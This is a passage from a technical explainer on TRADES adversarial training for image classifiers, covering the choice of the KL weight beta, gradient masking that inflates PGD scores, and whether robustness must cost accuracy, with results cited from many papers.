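Some later papers, such as *Robust Alignment* (2026), use $\lambda$ for the multiplier itself. Confusing the two conventions can lower robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, $\lambda = 5$ means $\beta = 0.2$, which gave 37.7% robust accuracy in their experiments, compared with 50.6% for $\beta = 5$. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses $\beta$ for the weight of a different penalty, which can be added to TRADES or to standard adversarial training. Below, $\beta$ always means the multiplier of the KL term.

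### The two extremes

At $\beta = 0$ the KL term disappears and TRADES becomes ordinary training, which produces networks with almost no robustness. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that TRADES also could not learn robust models when $\beta$ was below 0.1.

At the other extreme, a network can make the KL term exactly zero by giving every image the same probabilities. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, the best constant prediction is 0.1 for each class. Its loss is $\ln 10$, about 2.30, for any $\beta$. A network with the lowest possible loss must do at least as well, so its average KL term can't exceed $2.30/\beta$. This limit is 0.38 at $\beta = 6$ and 0.023 at $\beta = 100$.

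Whether a huge weight leads to a constant prediction depends on the data. If the KL term is zero, the prediction is the same throughout the region that an attacker can reach from each image. Where two such regions overlap, both images must get the same prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, the inputs fill a line without gaps, so all the regions are linked and the prediction must be constant everywhere. If the classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier can be accurate and have a KL term of zero, so it need not lose accuracy at any weight.

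### Why beta is not an exchange rate between the two errors

It is tempting to read $\beta = 6$ as a statement that one point of boundary error matters as much as six points of natural error. A weight with that meaning would multiply the boundary error itself:

$$R_{\text{nat}} + w\,R_{\text{bdy}}$$

In the earlier example with ten points on a line, a threshold of 5.5 gave a natural error of 0.1 and a boundary error of 0.3, and a threshold of 6.2 gave 0.2 for both. If we minimize the natural error plus $w$ times the boundary error, the threshold of 6.2 is better at $w = 2$ (0.6 against 0.7), and 5.5 is better at $w = 0.5$ (0.25 against 0.3). At $w = 1$ the sum is the robust error, which is 0.4 for both thresholds.

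The KL term doesn't count errors, so $\beta$ has no such meaning. As the earlier examples showed, an attack can flip a prediction and add almost nothing to the KL term, or leave the prediction unchanged and add a lot.

In experiments, robust accuracy keeps rising as $\beta$ increases well beyond 1, which confirms that $\beta$ is not simply an exchange rate between natural and boundary error. If it were, robust accuracy would be highest at $\beta = 1, where the objective would be the robust error itself. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that their parameter serves several purposes at once: it stands in for the function $\psi^{-1}$ that they dropped, sets the trade-off between the two errors, and controls how closely the surrogate approximates the boundary error. A good value therefore has to be found by experiment.

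### The original sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of beta between 0.1 and 5, and attacked each resulting network with 20-step PGD. The table shows eight of the ten values. The last column is the gain in robust accuracy since the previous row divided by the loss in clean accuracy.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
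|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% | 0.3 |

As beta increases from 0.1 to 1, robust accuracy rises by 18.2 points and clean accuracy falls by 4.3. From 1 to 5, robust accuracy rises by only 6.0 points and clean accuracy falls by 5.3. Above 3, clean accuracy falls by more than a point for each point gained in robust accuracy. Someone who valued the two equally would therefore choose 2 or 3, which give nearly the same sum of clean and robust accuracy.

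On MNIST, with a small convolutional network and a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Robust accuracy had already levelled off by a weight of 4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST behaves differently because the task is easier.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" concludes that TRADES is not very sensitive to the weight $\beta$ and that values from 1 to 10 give both high robustness and high accuracy. The paper's CIFAR-10 results mostly support this for weights of 1 and above. Below 1, robust accuracy drops quickly and the results become less repeatable. The reported spread in robust accuracy is 1.17 points at $\beta = 0.1$ and no more than 0.34 from 0.4 upwards.

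### How 6 and 5 became customary

Zhang and colleagues used weights of 1 and 6 in their main experiments. They give no specific reason for choosing 6, which lies just outside the range they had tested. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, it worked better than the sweep would suggest. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7, a gain of about two robust points for each clean point lost. On the smaller network, going from 1 to 5 had gained little more than one robust point for each clean point lost. The best weight thus depends on the network, and a larger network seems to tolerate a higher one.

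Later researchers mostly took 6 as the standard setting for CIFAR-10. *SORA*, for example, cites the original recommendation as its reason. *Robust Alignment* provides some independent support for the choice, as it found the highest robustness at weights of about 6 to 8.

A weight of 5 became common through work that trains on large amounts of synthetic data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adopted it along with most of the training recipe that Wang and colleagues had used in 2023 for a leading CIFAR-10 model. They searched for the best learning rate and batch size but kept the weight at 5. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used the same weight on five medical datasets that include CT scans and tissue slides, with a budget of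 $4/255$.

Small weights are also still used. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) sets $\beta$ to 1 when comparing TRADES with standard adversarial training, on the grounds that standard adversarial training has no comparable weight and tuning $\beta$ would give TRADES an unfair advantage. But 1 is not neutral, because the KL term and the boundary error are on different scales. In the original sweep, robust accuracy was about six points lower at $\beta = 1$ than at $\beta = 5$, so a comparison at 1 may understate how robust TRADES can be.

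The original sweep used only PGD. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, tested three weights with both PGD and AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-4:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.94% ± 1.84 | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| 6 | 84.21% ± 0.67 | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| 9 | 82.40% ± 0.30 | 53.12% | 49.88% |

Raising beta from 3 to 6 increases robust accuracy by about two points under both PGD and AutoAttack. Raising it from 6 to 9 adds 0.79 points under PGD but only 0.35 under AutoAttack, and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. PGD therefore makes high weights look somewhat better than they are, and these results support a beta close to the usual 6. Clean accuracy also varied six times as much between runs at a beta of 3 as at 9.

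Changing the perturbation budget used in training also adjusts the trade-off. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) lists results for TRADES combined with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights in a harmful direction during training. Reducing the training budget from $8/255$ to $4/255$ raised clean accuracy from 84.88% to 89.36% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.35% to 50.67%, about one robust point lost for each clean point gained. When Zhang and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 6 to 1 on the same architecture, they lost two robust points for each clean point. The comparison is rough because the training methods and attacks differ, but it suggests that lowering $\beta$ may sacrifice more robustness than reducing the budget does for the same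 gain in clean accuracy.

### Conflicting gradients

Waseda and colleagues attribute part of the harm from the KL term to gradient conflict between it and the classification loss. Two losses conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative, so a small gradient step that lowers one raises the other. The researchers measured this layer by layer during TRADES training and found conflict in many layers.

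Waseda and colleagues explain the conflict with a simplified loss that penalizes the distance between a network's internal representations of the clean and the attacked image. One part of its gradient pulls the attacked representation towards the clean one, which removes the effect of the attack, and the other part pulls the clean representation towards the attacked one, which corrupts it. When they trained with only the second part, the conflict became strong, and when they trained with only the first, it largely disappeared. The earlier calculation for the first cat photograph showed the same opposition in TRADES, where the cross-entropy raised the clean image's "cat" logit and the KL term lowered it.

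Their main remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the clean prediction as a fixed target, as virtual adversarial training does. They combined it with a change to batch normalization, the layers that rescale a network's internal values by their mean and spread across a batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so the modified network keeps separate normalization layers for each during training. These are the results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

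| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Modified TRADES, with both changes | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Modified TRADES without the stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Modified TRADES without separate normalization | 80.90% | 49.93% |

The full modification gains 4.4 points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness, so at least part of the trade-off in ordinary TRADES comes from how the method trains the network. It is less clear that gradient conflict is the reason. The stop-gradient without separate normalization gives slightly lower clean accuracy than plain TRADES. The modified loss also adds a cross-entropy term on attacked images and reverses the KL divergence, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient. In a test of the simplified loss on the same network, the stop-gradient alone raised the average cosine similarity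 between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, yet both clean and robust accuracy fell.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. At a minimum of the TRADES loss, the gradients with respect to the weights satisfy

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CE} = -\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

so unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions. Some conflict is what one should expect when training settles on a compromise between two goals, and it doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong. Nor does it require a KL term. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) studies the same problem in a weighted average of the cross-entropies on clean and attacked images.

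### Weights that vary

TRADES uses the same $\beta$ for every image and every stage of training. MART, a 2019 variant of TRADES, multiplies the KL term by $1 - p_y(x)$, so images that the network classifies badly get more weight. With $\beta = 6$, the first cat photograph ($p_y = 0.7$) would get an effective weight of 1.8 and the misclassified second one ($p_y = 0.3$) a weight of 4.2. In TRADES, more weight on a misclassified image would mostly stabilize the wrong answer. MART avoids some of this by replacing the clean cross-entropy with a loss that compares the prediction on the attacked image with the true label.

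In Waseda and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, MART had higher clean accuracy than TRADES but lower accuracy under AutoAttack, for two network sizes. With WideResNet-34-10, MART had 86.10% clean accuracy and 49.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, MART was more robust than TRADES with the smaller network and less robust with the larger one. Weighting by image therefore changed the balance between clean and robust accuracy without consistently improving both.

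Waseda and colleagues vary some weights during training. Their own method has one cross-entropy term for clean images and another for attacked ones. After each pass through the data, they set the weight on the attacked images to the network's clean training accuracy, and the weight on the clean images to one minus that. If the network gets 80% of clean images right, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With WideResNet-34-10, this rule reached 52.72% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.35% for the best of five fixed settings, which had 0.9 points more clean accuracy. With the smaller network, the rule only matched the best fixed settings. The weight on the stability penalty stays fixed, at 30 for the small network and 100 for the large one.

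Ye and colleagues object to tuning loss weights at all, because a weight determines how the losses combine but doesn't show how the resulting update affects the network's robustness. Their alternative, ExGrad, measures that effect for every batch. It computes gradients for clean images, for attacked images, and for attacked images with the network's weights also perturbed. It then tries a small step along each gradient, records how much the step widens the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit on attacked images, and chooses the combination with the best predicted effect. The three coefficients must add up to one, but they may be negative.

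In most batches, the chosen coefficient for the clean gradient was negative. The complete update usually still pointed partly in the same direction as the clean gradient, because the other two gradients partly do, so a negative coefficient doesn't mean that the network was unlearning clean images. A limit $R$ controls how far the coefficients may depart from equal weights. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 56.51% to 59.23% but reduced it under AutoAttack from 51.25% to 49.96%, so an adaptive rule can raise the PGD score while true robustness falls.

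All of these methods fix the balance when training ends, but Waseda and colleagues' network can still be adjusted afterwards by switching between its two sets of normalization layers. With the layers trained on attacked images, their 18-layer network scored 87.93% on clean images and 52.13% under PGD. With the layers trained on clean images and all other weights unchanged, it scored 92.84% and 1.98%. There are only these two settings, and a user would need to know whether an image had been attacked before choosing one. Waseda and colleagues criticize earlier methods for requiring this kind of knowledge, and their own method always uses the layers trained on attacked images.

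### When small weights produce false robustness

Lowering $\beta$ should make a network more accurate and less robust. Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that it can also produce a network that only appears robust. In some of their training runs, accuracy under PGD on validation images was disproportionately high compared with accuracy under AutoAttack on test images.

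Robust accuracy is normally a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at a weight of 3, the gap was 2.7 points, or about one twentieth of the PGD figure.

With the same settings, one random seed can lead to an inflated PGD score and another to a normal one. Li and colleagues found that inflated scores were more likely with a smaller $\beta$, smaller batches and a larger learning rate. Such scores were also more likely on datasets with more classes, so CIFAR-100 was worse affected than CIFAR-10.

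Li and colleagues identify the cause as gradient masking. Part of their evidence comes from the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how close an attack has come to a local maximum of its loss. If $g$ is the gradient of that loss at the attacked image $x'$, then for an $\ell_\infty$ budget

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\; g\rangle$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This estimates how much more the loss could rise if the attack moved from $x'$ to the best point in the budget and the gradient stayed the same. It is zero when every pixel value has moved to the edge of the budget in the direction of its gradient, which means that the attack has nothing left to gain.

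Suppose instead that all entries of the gradient are equally large and a quarter of the pixel values sit at the wrong edge. FOSC is then half of $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. A high value after ten steps means that the gradient still points somewhere the attack hasn't gone, as happens when the loss surface is so uneven that the gradient changes direction from one step to the next and directs the attack poorly. In the masking described earlier, by contrast, the gradient vanishes because the network is overconfident.

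Masking can arise because the TRADES loss depends on what the attack finds. A network can lower the measured KL term by becoming more stable or by becoming harder for ten-step PGD to search, and the loss is equally low in both cases. The earlier bound on robust error for the practical loss assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, so it doesn't apply to a masked network. Adversarial logit pairing, which has a similar penalty, lost most of its reported robustness under stronger PGD attacks in 2018.

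It is less clear why a small $\beta$ would make this more likely. One plausible explanation is that small batches and large learning rates both make parameter updates noisier, so training is more likely to move into a region where the loss surface is uneven, and a small $\beta$ may then do too little to bring it back. The pattern across settings fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The result is compatible with Dong and colleagues' finding that the gradients of TRADES are more stable than those of standard adversarial training. Their finding concerns how the gradient responds to changes in the network's weights, whereas Li and colleagues' failures concern the gradient with respect to the image. A network can therefore train smoothly even if its gradients with respect to the image mislead an attack.

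### Runs that recover and the noise remedy

Some of the unstable runs recovered without intervention. Their PGD scores were inflated for part of training and then returned to a normal distance from the AutoAttack scores. The same run can therefore look sound or unsound depending on when training stops. Researchers often keep the version of a network with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. This makes the problem worse, because even if a run is masked for only a few passes through the data, the inflated PGD scores may lead them to select a masked version.

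Based on these recoveries, Li and colleagues monitor FOSC during training and, when it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the input images to push the network out of the masked state without discarding the run. When a large gap appears, they also recommend simply changing the settings or retraining with a new seed.

This noise is separate from the tiny noise that starts every TRADES attack. The unstable runs also included that starting noise, so it does not prevent masking.

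### How much the instability matters

Defenders of TRADES can reply that the usual settings, a weight of 5 or 6 and large batches, should prevent most inflated scores, and that AutoAttack exposes those that still occur.

Bartoldson and colleagues' large-scale experiments support this reply. They used a weight of 5 and batches of 1,024 or 2,048 images. Their learning rate went as high as 0.3, but relative to batch size it was still less than half of Zhang and colleagues' original setting. They note that accuracy under their 40-step PGD attack tends to be only about one point higher than under AutoAttack, where their best model reached 74%. Even a weight of 3 isn't necessarily a problem on CIFAR-10, where Ye and colleagues found only the usual gap.

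A few successful runs can't show that failures are rare. If a setting failed in one run out of ten, five runs would all succeed about 59% of the time.

The reply also leaves out the experiments in which small weights are most useful. Researchers who map the trade-off between accuracy and robustness have to train at low values of $\beta$, and others deliberately set it to 1 for a fair comparison. Seven of the ten weights in the original sweep are below 3, and Zhang and colleagues tested all of them with PGD alone. The very low robust accuracy at 0.1 shows that masking did not dominate there, but without a stronger attack, nobody can tell how accurate the other figures are. AutoAttack would settle this for any particular network, but researchers usually monitor robustness during training with PGD because AutoAttack is much slower.

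Later work has begun to include checks that need less computation. Talluri's *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, computes FOSC before running compute-intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. False alarms are therefore uncommon, but the figure doesn't measure how many masked networks pass the check. Talluri also lists the safety of TRADES among five contradictions in the literature, with Li and colleagues disagreeing with those who use the method. That verdict rests on Li and colleagues' own experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

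## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The identity $R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$ does not imply that lowering one term raises the other. If the classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, some classifier has neither kind of error. An argument that robustness must reduce accuracy therefore needs a distribution on which the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one, and a reason to think that photographs follow such a distribution at the perturbation sizes researchers use. Several papers give such a distribution, and the dispute is mostly about whether photographs follow one.

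### Labels that alternate along a line

Zhang and colleagues spread inputs evenly over the line from 0 to 1 and divide that line into intervals of length $\epsilon$. The intervals' labels alternate between "−" and "+", starting with "−". The attacker's budget is also $\epsilon$, so the attacker can move any input into an interval with the opposite label.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
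|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true labels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "+" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A pairing argument shows that no classifier escapes the conflict. Pair each input $x$ in a "−" interval with $x + \epsilon$, which lies in the next "+" interval. If the classifier gets both right, an attacker can turn either into the other, so both are robust errors. If it gets one wrong, that input is a natural error and a robust error at once. Each pair thus contributes at least two errors, and averaging over the pairs gives

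$$R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{rob}} \ge 1$$

Both classifiers in the table reach this limit, so every point of natural error removed raises the lowest possible robust error by a point.

Zhang and colleagues state that their two-class objective leads to the accurate classifier as $\lambda \to \infty$ and to the constant one as $\lambda \to 0$. Of the two hinge-loss score functions compared earlier, one has the lower objective value when $\lambda < 2$ and the other when $\lambda > 2$.

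The KL loss in the code never makes this switch. Suppose the network gives the true label a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} + d$ everywhere. For small $d$ its loss is approximately

$$\ln 2 - 2d + (2 + 8\beta)\,d^2$$

The gain from leaning slightly toward the correct class is proportional to $d$, while the penalty for changing the prediction is proportional to $d^2$, so some positive $d$ always gives a lower loss than a constant prediction. At $\beta = 6$ the best value is about 0.02. Because the loss is convex in the probabilities, the same pairing of inputs shows that no other set of predictions does better. A network that minimized the loss exactly would classify every clean input correctly with 52% confidence and misclassify every input under attack. Raising $\beta$ brings the confidence closer to 50% but does not change any decision.

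The example assumes that the true label changes within the budget around every input. For photographs, this would mean that a change of at most $8/255$ could turn any picture of a cat into a genuine picture of something else.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) relies on a weaker assumption. In its example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

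When $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can barely affect the strong feature but can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

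Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a natural error of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. The attack reverses an ordinary example's weak features but leaves its strong feature correct, so the example looks exactly like an unmodified one from the opposite class whose strong feature is misleading. These misleading examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% natural error gets at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked ordinary examples right, which is 19% of the data. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

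More data doesn't help here, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for classes with Gaussian distributions. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training at any positive perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, apart from one special case. The most accurate classifier relies on low-noise directions even where the classes differ only slightly, and an adversary can erase slight differences most easily.

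Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they start by assuming that no classifier is both robust and highly accurate. People seem to be an obvious counterexample when the task is classifying photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

### How far apart the classes are in real datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), including TRADES lead author Hongyang Zhang, tested the premise in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they found the nearest image with a different label in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

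| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget | Smaller distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

They set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Every remaining distance is more than twice the budget.

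Yang and colleagues then proved that if the classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class withstands any change up to $r$. An input starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other, and moving it by $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so no other class can become closer than its own. If the CIFAR-10 classes as a whole were as far apart as these images, a perfect classifier could withstand changes of about $27/255$. They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Tsipras and colleagues' example doesn't contradict the theorem, because its classes overlap.

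The measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem, because any finite sample tends to look well separated in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a sample of 60,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with 10,000 weak features, any two examples will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, which is over sixty times the budget. This sample would pass Yang and colleagues' test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict on its distribution. Yang and colleagues concede that they measured samples and not the distribution. They expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on test sets, but this sample would have no close pairs either, and accuracy on it would still conflict with robustness.

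A robust classifier may also exist but require an impractically large network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that some well-separated classes require networks whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even without an attacker. It also notes that real images may have structure that makes the task easier.

If accuracy and robustness are compatible on these datasets, trained networks must lack one or the other for a different reason, which Yang and colleagues believe is poor generalization. On CIFAR-10, their TRADES network with $\beta = 6$ scored 98.9% on clean training images and 91.2% on attacked ones, compared with 84.5% and 48.6% on test images. The network was large enough to fit nearly all the training images, clean or attacked, but it did much worse on new images, especially attacked ones.

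Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Adding it to TRADES on SVHN with $\beta = 3$ raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 with $\beta = 6$, robust accuracy rose to 52.3%, but clean accuracy hardly changed and stayed nine points below an ordinary network's. These robust accuracies come from a ten-step PGD attack and are probably somewhat too high.

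### Too little data

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that unlimited data removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy if no permitted change to an input alters its label distribution. The best possible predictor then has the same loss with and without an attack. Any other predictor has a robust loss at least as high as its ordinary loss, which is at least as high as the best predictor's. The best predictor therefore minimizes both losses, and a rich enough model would learn it by training on either one.

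Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the objectives can still diverge when data is limited. Their simplest example predicts a number from three inputs with a linear rule. Suppose the true weights of the first two inputs are 1 and 0, and the only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$. The learner picks the rule with the smallest weights that fits this example, so it sets the first two weights to 0. If the correctly labelled example $(1, 1, 0)$ is added, the smallest first two weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, predictions get worse overall, even though the new example was correct. Adversarial training also adds correct examples, and the way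 a learner fits them may likewise make its predictions worse.

On real images from CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training loses less clean accuracy as the labelled training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had found a seemingly opposite pattern. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but fell behind ordinary training when there were more. The two patterns may occur at different stages as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which the gap in clean accuracy first widens and then closes with more data if the attacker is too weak to change the true label, but never closes if the attacker is stronger.

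The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues studied is robust self-training, the scheme described earlier in which an ordinary network labels the extra images. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this gives no higher clean error than ordinary training and a robust error equal to the clean error. On CIFAR-10 they used a WideResNet-28-10, 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step PGD attack at $8/255$:

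| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, standard adversarial loss | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training with the TRADES loss raised clean accuracy by 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 7.7 points. These gains depended on the labels for the extra images. A method that used the same images only to penalize unstable predictions reached 83.2% clean accuracy and 56.5% robust accuracy, about the same as TRADES without them. The extra images reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. An ordinary network was 11.2 points more accurate on clean images than the TRADES network without the extra images, and still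 6.7 points more accurate when both learned from them.

### Whether the definition is at fault

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the target of adversarial training. The usual objective compares the network's prediction on the attacked input $x'$ with the label of the original input $x$. It thereby rewards constant predictions throughout the budget, even where the truth is not constant. If $\pi(x)$ stands for the true label probabilities at $x$, the usual robust loss and their replacement, SCORE, are

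$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(x) \,\|\, p(x')\right)\right], \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(x') \,\|\, p(x')\right)\right]$$

SCORE is zero when the network's probabilities match the true probabilities everywhere, so the classifier that follows the true labels on the alternating line is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. SCORE applies the error-region definition of an attack to probabilities instead of labels.

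Nobody can minimize SCORE directly on photographs, because the attack would need to know how the true probabilities change with the pixels. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance, one that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For any such distance,

$$\left|R_{\text{usual}} - C\right| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where $C$ is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual loss helps at first, but pushing it below $C$ forces SCORE up again, because the network becomes smoother than the truth. In their one-dimensional demonstration $C$ was about 0.12, and SCORE started to rise when the usual loss reached that value. The same reasoning extends to TRADES. With a true distance in both of its terms and $\beta \ge 1$, its objective lies between the usual loss and $1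 + 2\beta$ times that loss.

Replacing KL with squared error in existing methods put their models near the top of RobustBench. This is stronger evidence for squared error than for the new definition, because the training loss still compares attacked images with the original label. The inequality also limits the objection, since $C$ is zero and the two losses are equal if no permitted change alters the true label probabilities. In that case, the definition can't be what reduces accuracy.

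*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes the definition of robustness in another way, called "probabilistic robustness", which lets the classifier fail on a small proportion of the permitted changes. This eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in theory and in experiments. An attacker who searches for those rare changes would still succeed, so this standard is reasonable for random disturbances but poor for deliberate attacks.

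### What people see in attacked images

Pang and colleagues' objection matters in practice only if changes of $8/255$ can alter what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images for which AutoAttack fooled their best model. GPT-4 and three team members classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The team members then classified the clean versions.

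On average, people correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. Assuming they would also have correctly labeled the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label is based on this figure. It agrees with the team's scaling laws, which predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however large the model and training set become.

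The attack accounts for roughly six of those ten percentage points. People also misjudged some of the original images, since their accuracy was only about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The team's stricter count supports this. They called an image invalid unless two of the four judges, or one confident judge, gave the original label, which made 727 images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the model and most of the judges agreed on the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

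The panel was small and not very independent, since all three raters came from the research team. Other papers offer some informal support. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, picked the attacker's target for images changed by $8/255$. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people recognize images with changes of this size as tampered with more than 80% of the time, which shows that the changes are visible but not that they alter the class.

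Invalid images limit robust accuracy, but they don't necessarily reduce clean accuracy. Suppose an attack makes a horse look like a deer. A classifier that agrees with human judgment will label the image "deer", and the benchmark will count this as a robust error. Labeling it "horse" would avoid the error, and would hurt clean accuracy only if natural photographs of deer also fell in the same region of input space. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test whether they do. Their study therefore explains part of the gap between 74% and 100% robust accuracy, but much less of the drop in clean accuracy.

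Some researchers cite human vision as proof that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since people recognize photographs despite small changes. Existing robust networks do not seem to approximate human vision closely. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched individual choices about half the time. The average had to be one half, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice. A more informative test used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

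### How large the cost has to be

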